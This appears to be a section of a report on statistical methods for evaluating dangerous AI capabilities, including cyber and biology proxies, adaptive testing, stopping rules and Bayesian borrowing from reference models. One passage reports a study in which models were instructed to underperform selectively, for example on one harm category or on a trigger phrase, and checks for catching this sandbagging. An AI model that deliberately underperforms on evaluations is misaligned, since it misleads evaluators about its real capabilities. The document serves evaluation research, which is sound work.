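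The structured model's clearer advantage is that its results are easier to interpret. With the observational method, the first component always accounted for at least 73% of the variation, so an evaluator learns little more than that some models are better than others. The three largest factors in the structured model had shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns associates the first with simple parsing and counting, the second with reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third with keeping track of many steps. An evaluator could ask which of these abilities a long attack needs, and whether the target model is unusually strong or weak in it.

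The method would be hard to use on a new frontier model, though, because it needs the model's parameter count, which developers rarely publish. Size may also predict capabilities less well than it used to. The data came from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025, when its creators judged that its tests no longer captured the progress models were making in reasoning and acting as agents. Kearns did not test any dangerous capabilities and says that future work should test them.

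### Predicting one benchmark from another

Two 2026 studies tried to predict individual answers to questions no model had attempted. Both used the AUROC (here called the AUC), mostly to measure how well a method ranks the questions a model answers correctly above those it gets wrong.

*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled each question with the abilities it required, and experts checked samples of the labels. The researchers estimated the abilities of 41 models from part of a benchmark and predicted which of the remaining questions each model would answer correctly. They also estimated abilities from one benchmark and predicted results on another. The AUC was between 0.80 and 0.89 within a benchmark. Across benchmarks, the average AUCs were between 0.77 and 0.81, although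 the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.77 to 0.86.

The method lost little accuracy when moving between benchmarks, but all three were mathematics tests. It also scored 0.79 in physics, 0.77 in chemistry and 0.78 in computer science. Zhang and colleagues drew up a separate list of abilities for each of these subjects, so the scores are not evidence that results in mathematics predict results in chemistry.

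Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tried to predict performance between less similar tasks, using 11 kinds that included mathematics and factual recall. Their method converts the text of each question into numbers that represent its meaning, then learns how each model does on questions with similar numbers. They tested how well the predictions ranked the models on a given question and the questions for a given model.

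The rankings of models and questions were both good when training and test questions came from the same kind of task. When they came from different kinds, the ranking of models was still good for some pairs of tasks, but the ranking of questions was often close to guessing. These figures also overstate typical performance, because Shang and colleagues reported the 90th percentile of the AUC, which only the best tenth of questions or models exceeded. They warn against using such predictions in place of direct tests on representative data.

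The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues predicted from one test to another in the same subject, using labels for the skills each question needed, while Shang and colleagues predicted between tasks that may need quite different skills. Together, the studies suggest that a model's position relative to other models carries over better than its particular successes and failures. An evaluator might reasonably predict that T will do about as well as C on a new test without knowing which attack steps T will fail.

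Zhang and colleagues also gave all unfamiliar questions the same neutral difficulty, so their method can have a high AUC and still be badly wrong about how many questions a model will solve. Decisions about a threshold usually depend on that number.

All these results come from ordinary subjects such as mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They are good evidence that scores have a shared structure, but only indirect evidence about cyberattacks or weapons.

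### Harmless questions in place of dangerous ones

Another approach is to test the target on harmless questions from the dangerous field. For example, a question about how a virus enters a cell belongs to the same science as a question about making a virus more harmful, but it reveals nothing dangerous. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) settled for this approach in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They write that the ideal test would contain realistic, high-risk requests with answers written by experts, but that they knew of no such test and that publishing one could help an attacker.

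They use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless. Even when a model would refuse, the toolkit can read off which of the four answers it considers most likely. A separate set of openly dangerous requests measures how often the model complies. The toolkit then multiplies the two:

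effective dangerous capability = accuracy on harmless questions × share of dangerous requests answered

The multiplication assumes that a model is as accurate on the dangerous requests as on the harmless questions. Suppose it answers 80% of the harmless questions correctly and complies with 90% of the dangerous requests. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 72% for the share of dangerous requests it answers accurately. If only half of its answers to those requests are accurate, the true figure is 45%. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is a proxy and may overestimate capability in this way.

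The accuracy figures also need to be corrected for guessing, which alone would give 25%. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the smallest model (1 billion parameters) answered about 55% of the biology questions correctly and the largest (405 billion) about 85%. After a standard correction, the scores are 40% and 80%, so the small model knows about half as much as the large one, not nearly two-thirds as the uncorrected scores would suggest.

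The stand-in can also make a model look safer than it is. Multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model can plan an experiment, find out why one failed or use specialised software, so they would underestimate the danger of a model that is unusually good at these things. Knowledge is also an unreliable guide to the other steps in misuse. Across the 12 commercial models in *FUSE*, hazardous knowledge, resistance to manipulation and the severity of harmful answers correlated with one another at only 0.33 to 0.56.

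Stand-in tests are most useful for identifying models that lack the basic knowledge a dangerous capability requires. A model that does little better than guessing on harmless virology questions is unlikely to be able to guide anyone through dangerous virology, provided the evaluators tried hard to get its best answers. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model could give such guidance.

### A lag that depends on the test

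Even within one dangerous field, models can do well on one kind of test and poorly on another. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. It concluded that the best open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

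AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website. The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimated that an expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Result on the 32-step attack |
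|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the strongest cyber models even when it came out. An evaluator who had only the narrow results might have predicted that V4-Pro would match Opus 4.5 on the long attack too. The relation between performance on narrow tasks and on long attacks in Anthropic's models did not hold for DeepSeek's. The prediction for T could have the same kind of transfer error if A, B and C came from another developer.

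AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also cannot tell from the results whether a model stopped because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. A model that loses track of long plans would probably also struggle with other long tasks, while a model that lacks one hacking skill might do well on them.

AISI says that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its results, so they do not show, for example, that open-weight models are also 4 to 7 months behind in biology. The lag depends on which tests are used and when. It had changed within a year and differed between two sets of cyber tests. AISI adds that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

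A later test somewhat supports that caution. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench, the test of working attacks mentioned earlier. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest levels.

### From answers on a screen to work in a laboratory

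The largest extrapolation is from what a model can answer to what a person can do with its help. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its baseline for PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and later exceeded it by up to 60%. If such scores carried over directly to laboratory work, beginners with access to these models should do much better at it than beginners without.

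*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their main goal was to complete three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type commonly used in gene therapy. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

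Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate with models between about 1.6% and 17%.

The trial had so few successes that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it does not show that the models were useless. It would have needed about 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% at the usual 5% significance level.

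Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in the study and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more precise than the main result, but less trustworthy than if they had planned the analysis in advance.

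The records of what participants asked the models help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For assembling DNA, participants needed them to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show hands-on skills such as how to hold a pipette, which a written benchmark hardly tests.

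The trial used models from mid-2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people may have become better at using them, so the small benefit in this trial is a poor upper bound for a model like Mythos 5.2. The trial also involved beginners, whereas a threshold such as CB-2 concerns replacing scarce experts. Even so, high scores on biology questions did not predict a large gain in the laboratory for these models, and nobody should assume that they do for later models without a similar trial.

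### Which predictions have support

The evidence best supports predicting a model's average score on one ordinary test from its scores on several others, when the reference models include some with a similar mix of strengths. A model's rough rank among other models may also carry over between quite different tasks, though not reliably. The agent results from Ruan and colleagues, and the link between Epoch's index and METR's time horizons, extend this evidence to longer computer tasks. It is therefore reasonable to expect a model with much better coding and reasoning scores to be better at cyberattacks too.

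The evidence does not support a precise prediction of how much better the model will be at a particular kind of attack, especially when the reference models come from another developer. There is even less support for predicting biology capabilities from cyber results, or practical help in a laboratory from results on written biology tests. In these cases, a high prediction is a good reason to test the model directly, but a low one is a weak reason to skip the test, because the prediction could be far too low if the model has an unusual strength or someone finds a better way to use it.

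An evaluator who had only T's science and coding scores could say that T would probably complete between 18% and 48% of the long exercises, assuming that they depend only on some mix of those two skills. T's 28 successes on the short cyber tasks are better evidence than either score, because those tasks test some of the skills that the long exercises need.

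## Choosing the few direct tests and getting more from them

If the transfer assumption holds, the hypothetical model T would complete between 14% and 38% of the long attack exercises. The evaluator can check this only by running T on some of them. Each exercise is expensive, so suppose the budget covers ten. With so few, it matters a lot which exercises the evaluator chooses and what the results can rule out.

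### Which task is most informative

An evaluator learns almost nothing from watching a model succeed at a task it was nearly certain to solve, or fail one that was far too hard for it. A result is most informative when the model has an even chance. In the two-parameter item response formula, the information from one task is

information = slope² × P × (1 − P),

where P is the model's chance of success. With a slope of 1, that is 0.25 when P is 50%, 0.09 when it is 90% and 0.01 when it is 99%. It takes about 25 nearly certain tasks to provide as much information as one even-chance task. A steep slope also helps, since doubling it quadruples the information.

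Information adds up across tasks, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 / √(total information). T's 40 short tasks provided 8.4 units of information, which gave the standard error of 0.35. Ten more tasks that T had an even chance of solving would reduce it to 0.30, while ten that T had a 95% chance of solving would reduce it only to 0.34.

### Why a decision needs tasks near the threshold

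T's estimated ability is 0.85, so tasks with a difficulty of about 0.85 are the most informative for measuring it. But the evaluator mainly wants to know whether T has reached the threshold, which corresponds to an ability of 2. Designers of professional licensing exams also need to know who passes and have little use for a precise score. *A Comparison of Three Statistical Testing Procedures for Computerized Classification Testing* (Haring, 2014) contrasts tests with questions near the candidate's estimated ability and pass-or-fail tests with questions near the pass mark.

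One reason to test near the pass mark is that no decision depends on whether a very weak model has an ability of −1 or −1.5. For a model closer to the pass mark, like T, the formula gives less reason to prefer either kind of task.

| Difficulty of the task | T's chance if its ability is 0.85 | T's chance if its ability is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 50% | 76% |
| 2 | 24% | 50% |

The gap is 26 percentage points in both rows, so both kinds of task separate the two possibilities about equally well. This fits the simulations in *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing*, where three ways of choosing questions produced very similar results.

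The better reason to use tasks near the threshold is that only the long exercises can reveal transfer error. An evaluator worried about transfer error should therefore spend most of the budget on tasks that closely resemble the danger, even though T will probably fail most of them.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each task based on how the model did on earlier ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) introduces Fluid Benchmarking, an adaptive test for language models.

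1. Estimate the difficulty and slope of every item from models that have already taken the whole benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models.
2. Give the new model a starting ability estimate.
3. Run the item that provides the most information at the current estimate.
4. Update the estimate. After a correct answer the next item is usually harder, and after a wrong one it is usually easier.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

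They tried this on six models at many points during training, when a model's ability changes quickly. To check whether a short test measured the intended ability, they used it to predict a model's rank on a different benchmark of the same ability. The table shows how many places the prediction was off on average.

| Items used | Random items, share correct | Random items, ability estimate | Fluid Benchmarking |
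|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten well-chosen items did nearly as well as 500 random ones. More than half of the improvement at ten items came from replacing the share of correct answers with an ability estimate. An evaluator can make that change without choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, the choice made almost no difference.

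Fluid Benchmarking also selected fewer mislabelled questions than random selection did, because such questions tend to have low slopes. In a 100-item test drawn from MMLU, it included 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. The number of items needed for a given precision ranged from about 20 to more than 80 during one model's training, so a fixed-length test would have been too long at some points or too short at others.

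Fluid Benchmarking also has trouble with items that no reference model has solved, because it gives them all the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than every reference will quickly reach these items, and the method then cannot rank them by difficulty or measure how far the model is ahead of the references. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the difficulty estimates regularly, but this requires results from models at least as strong as the new one.

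*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the method closer to dangerous capabilities, on six safety benchmarks that include the biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. With 78 of the 1,273 biology questions, the adaptive test produced a ranking of models that had a correlation of 0.90 with the full set's ranking, compared with 0.86 for random questions. That gain is modest, and it concerns the order of the models, whereas a threshold decision depends on how capable a model is. On SafetyBench, random selection was better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 questions, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 with 3,000. Both benchmarks were also calibrated on only 29 models.

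Spagliardi and colleagues expect adaptive selection to help most when a few items separate models much better than the rest. They recommend it for expensive tests that evaluators will use on many models. Estimating the items' difficulties may cost more than it saves if evaluators will run the test only once.

Skipping a test saves more when the test is an expensive agent task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) describes an adaptive test of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified that starts from an estimate based on earlier agents' results. Before the new agent had attempted any tasks, this estimate was as accurate as one based on about ten randomly chosen tasks, which would be the whole budget for T. But the starting estimate is itself a prediction from reference models, so it may be wrong in the cases the direct tests are meant to catch.

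Evaluators can also stop runs early when they seem bound to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that predicting success or failure from an agent's behaviour partway through a task saved 13% to 26% of the steps on three agent benchmarks. The steps budgeted for ten exercises would then cover 11 to 13. But the predictor learned from other agents, so it could cut off a new model that recovers from bad starts better than they did, making the model look weaker than it is.

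### Short safety tests and signs of sandbagging

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tried adaptive testing on the 192 models and eight safety benchmarks described earlier. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. Testing with so few items cost 97–99% less than running the full benchmark. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

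These benchmarks measure safety behaviour, not dangerous capability. A ten-item test that accurately reproduces a model's refusal score does not show whether the model could carry out an attack if it stopped refusing.

The method for detecting sandbagging is more relevant to capability tests. A model that underperforms on only some items may fail easy ones while passing hard ones, which is an unlikely pattern even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models instructions saying that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instructions told some models to do this on every item, some only in one category of harm, and some only when a certain phrase appeared. The researchers set the check to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

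| Where the model was told to change its behaviour | Share of runs the check flagged |
|---|---|
| One category of harm | 90% |
| Items with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every item | 35% |

The check often misses a model that changes its behaviour everywhere, because such a model answers like an ordinary model of different ability. Comparing the result with an earlier ability estimate for the same model caught 84% of these cases, and using both checks caught 94–97% of all three kinds. But a new model may have no earlier estimate. The tested models were also following simple instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that such models may be easier to catch than one that varies its answers strategically.

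An evaluator could look for the same pattern in T's results, which include two failures on tasks that C solved every time. A few surprises like these are normal in 40 tasks, but their transcripts are good ones to read first.

### When the budget removes the hardest tasks

The hardest tasks are usually the most expensive, so evaluators often drop them first. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulated how this affects the detection of a dangerous capability. The simulation used METR's data, in which tasks that took a person twice as long cost about twice as much to run on a model. It tested a hypothetical series of models every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the length of task they could complete doubling roughly every seven months. The threshold for the dangerous capability was a task length of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 12 days.

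A full test covered tasks ranging from those a model would solve 90% of the time to those it would solve 10% of the time. When the budget was too small for a full test, the simulation removed the hardest tasks until the rest fit. Bova compared two ways to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. One adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving more weight to harder levels. The other fits an S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is METR's time horizon.

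The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With less, it detected the crossing late or missed it, while the fitted curve detected it on time even after large budget cuts.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a test has five levels with weights from 1 to 5, and the threshold is a score of 8. A model that solves 95%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 20% of the tasks at the five levels scores

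0.95 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.15,

which is just above the threshold. If the evaluator drops the two hardest levels, the same model scores 5.15. Even a perfect model would score only 6, so the test could never raise the alarm.

Bova's result is a good reason to estimate ability from task difficulty instead of adding up points. But the simulation favoured the fitted curve because it generated the models' results from a curve of the same shape. It also gave every model the same slope, although Bova found that the slopes of real models varied quite a lot. An evaluator who drops the long tasks will not find out if a real model's success rate on them departs from the curve, so even a few results from the hardest level are valuable.

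### What ten exercises can rule out

Suppose a model fails all ten of the exercises it takes. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. A model with a success rate of p fails n independent exercises in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator can exclude any rate for which this probability is below 5%, so the highest rate left is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For ten exercises, p is 26%. It falls below 5% only if the model fails at least 59 exercises with no successes. Dividing 3 by the number of failures approximates p, giving 30% for ten and 5.1% for 59.

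| Exercises | Successes | Highest success rate not excluded, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 45% |
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 2 | 51% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | just under 5% |

A high threshold is therefore easy to exclude if the model never succeeds, since five failures are enough to exclude a 50% success rate. But if the threshold is as low as one successful attack in twenty attempts, no affordable set of day-long exercises is likely to show that a model is below it.

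Suppose that T takes ten randomly chosen long exercises and completes two. This 20% success rate is close to the 24% predicted from the reference models. But a model with a true success rate of 50% would complete two or fewer about 5.5% of the time, so the ten exercises alone do not quite exclude the threshold at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the ten exercises are a random sample of those the threshold refers to. If the evaluator chose them adaptively, the share of successes depends on which exercises T got, so the evaluator has to estimate T's ability with the item response formula instead. The bound still does not account for better elicitation.

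### Repeated attempts are not new tasks

Letting the model try ten exercises six times each is not a valid way to reach 59 failures, because attempts at the same exercise tend to succeed or fail together. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) treats repeated trials as a way to estimate one model's chance of passing one particular item. Even a thousand attempts at the same ten exercises would not show whether the model can pass an eleventh.

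The effect can be strong. On the 40 short tasks, the invented model C had the same result in all three attempts on 31 tasks, and the correlation between two attempts at the same task is about 0.63.

A standard formula converts k attempts at each of n tasks into an equivalent number of independent tasks:

equivalent number = n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation).

With ten exercises, six attempts at each and a correlation of 0.63 between attempts at the same exercise, the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 14 independent exercises. If all 60 failed, we could rule out success rates above roughly 19%. That is a modest improvement on the 26% limit from ten failures with one attempt per exercise, and it takes six times as many attempts. If new exercises are available, running them is better than repeating the old ones.

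Repeated attempts are still useful when an attacker could also try repeatedly. If a model succeeds at an exercise 10% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Whoever sets the threshold has to specify whether it refers to success on a single attempt or within several.

### Deciding when to stop

T's result was so close to the limit that the evaluator might want to run one more exercise and check again, but doing this repeatedly increases the risk of error. Suppose an evaluator recalculates the bound after every exercise, up to 20, and stops as soon as the bound excludes 50%. A model whose true rate is exactly 50% would then pass as below the threshold about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, notes that reliable early stopping requires a valid sequential rule, which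 accounts for the repeated checks.

The classic stopping rule is the sequential probability ratio test, one of three types that Thompson lists in a guide to pass-or-fail tests. The evaluator chooses two success rates to tell apart, here 50% (at the threshold) and 25% (clearly below it), and keeps a running ratio of how probable the results are under each rate.

1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each success, multiply it by 0.5 / 0.25 = 2.
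3. After each failure, multiply it by 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3.
4. Stop and treat the model as at the threshold if the ratio reaches 19. Stop and treat it as below if the ratio falls to 1/19.

The limits of 19 and 1/19 keep the risk of each kind of mistake at about 5%. Five successes or eight failures in a row would end the test. If the true rate is 25%, the test takes a little over 20 exercises on average, compared with about 40 for an equally reliable fixed-length test. T's two successes and eight failures give a ratio of 2² × (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.16, which is between the limits, so the evaluator should continue if the budget allows.

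The evaluator has to choose the rule before seeing any results. The test can also run for a long time if the model's true rate is between 25% and 50%, so the evaluator has to set a maximum length and decide what happens if the test reaches it. It is sensible to treat a model that reaches this limit as not yet cleared, because a mistake could be harmful.

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) shortens testing by using earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly. It then computes an interval that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. Hsu and Shekhar found that choosing questions at random sometimes did better than choosing them adaptively.

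### Learning from tasks that every model solves

All these methods score each task only as a success or a failure, so they don't help once a test is saturated. But two models that solve the same task may do so quite differently. For example, one may find the flaw immediately while the other first tries a dozen approaches that fail. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other institutions, tested whether these differences can predict performance on harder tasks.

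The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group as references for the next. The main results covered 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, each with seven or eight reference models. The tasks came from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

An item counted as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to these items, so they could not use a target model's failures. The other, harder items were used to measure each model's actual ability with item response theory.

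The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model read two correct solutions to the same task and picked the one it judged to be from the more capable model. It compared each pair twice, once in each order. The researchers then converted these choices into an ability estimate.

1. Compare the reference models with one another. Their abilities are known, so this shows how often the judge prefers the stronger model for a given gap in ability.
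2. Find the sensitivity that best fits those comparisons in the equation

   log-odds that the judge prefers model X to model Y = sensitivity × (ability of X − ability of Y).

3. Compare the target with each reference and use the equation to calculate the gap between them. If the sensitivity is 0.5 and the judge prefers the target 62% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.5, so the target is about one unit stronger.
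4. Average the estimates from all the references, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge was more reliable.

The baseline predicted that every target had the average ability of the reference models. The table shows the average squared error, on a scale where one unit means roughly what it meant for model T.

| Field | Baseline | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
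| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

A squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical error of about half a unit, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. Three other methods did much worse, with overall errors between 0.86 and 1.01. They used features such as a transcript's length, a numerical summary of its text, or a judge's score for one transcript at a time.

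The baseline was easy to beat, because it assumed that new models would be no better than those of the previous half-year. On the study's overall ability scores, the average coding model gained 1.2 units between early and late 2025. Predicting the same gain again for the early 2026 models would have given a squared error of about 0.14, compared with 0.11 for pairwise judging. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives 0.13, compared with 0.20 for pairwise judging. These comparisons are rough, since the study measured its errors only on the harder items, where the gaps between models seem to be wider, but they suggest that much of pairwise judging's apparent advantage over the baseline could come from knowing that models improve.

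The definition of saturation also helped the method. The target models could fail some "saturated" items, and the researchers removed those transcripts, so the tasks were not equally easy for every model. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's error. In science, the error was higher than the baseline's.

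The judge also may not pick the better work. In one published example, it preferred the solution with the longer derivation and did not mention a mathematical slip in it. The judge might therefore overrate models that explain themselves at length and underrate those that answer briefly. More transcripts would not correct this bias, and in at least one case the predictions got worse as the researchers added items.

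The cybersecurity results are the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Transcripts of coding and cyber tasks also predicted ability in mathematics and science about as well as those fields' own transcripts did, but predicting cyber ability from mathematics transcripts gave an error of 1.16, which was not significantly better than the baseline. Hiding the model's reasoning raised the error in cybersecurity from 0.20 to 0.75, which matters because many developers do not show outsiders their models' full reasoning. The study did not include tests of help with biological weapons.

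Pairwise judging is cheap compared with dangerous-capability tests. It cost between $55 and $105 for all the models in one half-year. For the invented model T, the evaluator already has transcripts of at least 22 short tasks that both T and C solved, so a judge could compare the transcripts without running T again.

The method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. These models work through a problem at length before answering, which none of the reference models from late 2024 did. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning targets and 6.20 for the five reasoning targets. Pairwise judging underestimated each of the five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With errors of that size, a model estimated to have a 20% chance of success on a task with a slope of 1 would really have a 67% to 83% chance.

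When the researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the error fell to 3.37, still far above the error for the other targets, so unfamiliar text was only part of the problem. The method based on transcript length and similar features did even worse, with an average squared error of 578 in mathematics. The baseline, which ignores the transcripts and assumes that the new models are no stronger than the old ones, had an error of 3.41. It was also badly wrong, but an evaluator would have done better with it than with the feature-based method.

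## Weighing the reference models against the direct tests

Suppose the invented model T completes four of the ten long exercises instead of two. Its direct result is then 40%, while the prediction from the reference models was 24%. Ten exercises are too few to measure T's success rate precisely, and the prediction may be wrong for T in particular, so the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give the direct result and the prediction.

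### Ignoring, pooling or borrowing

If the evaluator ignored the reference models and used only T's ten exercises, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 70%. Transfer error can't affect this estimate, but the interval is too wide to be much use, and the estimate leaves out the results of A, B and C on the long exercises.

At the other extreme, the evaluator could pool the models fully, which means assuming that short tasks predict long exercises in exactly the same way for T as for the references. The only uncertainty then comes from the noise in T's results on its 40 short tasks. On the log-odds scale, the prediction is 0.85 − 2 = −1.15, with a standard error of 0.345, and the 50% threshold is at 0. The prediction is 3.3 standard errors below the threshold, so T's chance of passing (having a true success rate above 50%) is 0.04%. That estimate is far too confident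 because it assumes T behaves just like three other models.

The evaluator can also rely partly on the references, by using their prediction but allowing T to deviate from it. The standard deviation of the transfer error measures the size of a typical deviation. When it is zero, the models are fully pooled, and the references count for less as it grows.

### When borrowing is reasonable

Partial borrowing assumes that the target and the references are exchangeable. This means that, before seeing the target's results, the evaluator may expect the target to deviate from the references' pattern, but thinks it is as likely to do better than the pattern predicts as to do worse.

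The models have to be exchangeable only in how much better or worse they do on the long exercises than their short tasks suggest. They can differ in overall capability. T is stronger than B and weaker than C, but the prediction already accounts for that.

Exchangeability fails when the evaluator knows something relevant about T that does not apply to the references. If T's developer trained it on tasks lasting several days and nobody trained A, B or C that way, T will probably do better than predicted. The evaluator should then raise the prediction (adding 0.5 to the log-odds would take it from 24% to 34%) or look for references with similar training, rather than widen the interval in both directions. This applied to the first reasoning models, which pairwise judging badly underestimated, because evaluators knew that they worked differently from the older models.

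Drug regulators face the same question when a company wants to use old trial results in the analysis of a new trial. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes two diabetes drugs for which analyses of children's trials borrowed from trials in adults. Reviewers accepted this because the underlying disease is similar in both groups, although it progresses differently. The guidance also describes a brain cancer trial and a pancreatic cancer trial that use results from control patients who joined earlier, with a statistical model meant to account for changes in outcomes over time. AI evaluators have more reason to worry about such changes, because if each generation of models handles long tasks better than its short-task scores suggest, every new model will exceed estimates based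 on earlier models.

Even when nobody can say in which direction the target model is likely to differ from the reference models, it may differ in important ways that nobody knows about. *Application of Bayesian methods to accelerate rare disease drug development* makes this point about patient populations and recommends building some scepticism into the analysis from the start.

### Hierarchical models

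Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that seem plausible before the new results come in. Combining the prior with the results gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards. In a hierarchical Bayesian model, the prior for one AI model comes partly from the results of the others. For T and its references, the model could be

log-odds of success on long exercises = ability − difficulty + deviation,

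where each model's deviation comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The width of that curve is the standard deviation of the transfer error. A computer can estimate the difficulty, the width and all the deviations together.

Like the bell curve for abilities described earlier, this pulls each model's estimate towards the common pattern, an effect called shrinkage. In the simplest case, according to the FDA, a subgroup's estimate is a weighted average of its own result and the overall result.

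AISI has built software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue in *HiBayES* that AI test results are naturally hierarchical, with repeated attempts grouped within questions, questions within subjects, and so on. Analyses that ignore these groups tend to understate uncertainty. They also argue that the usual methods need at least 20 to 30 results per group, which evaluators may not be able to afford when a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

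In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered about 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average of all the answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two subjects' scores, with an interval wide enough to include both.

Another example used 165 agent tasks, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks, an AI model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a version of the statistical model that gives each task its own success rate. An evaluator who ran T several times on each long exercise would need something similar, because repeated attempts at one exercise do not count as new exercises.

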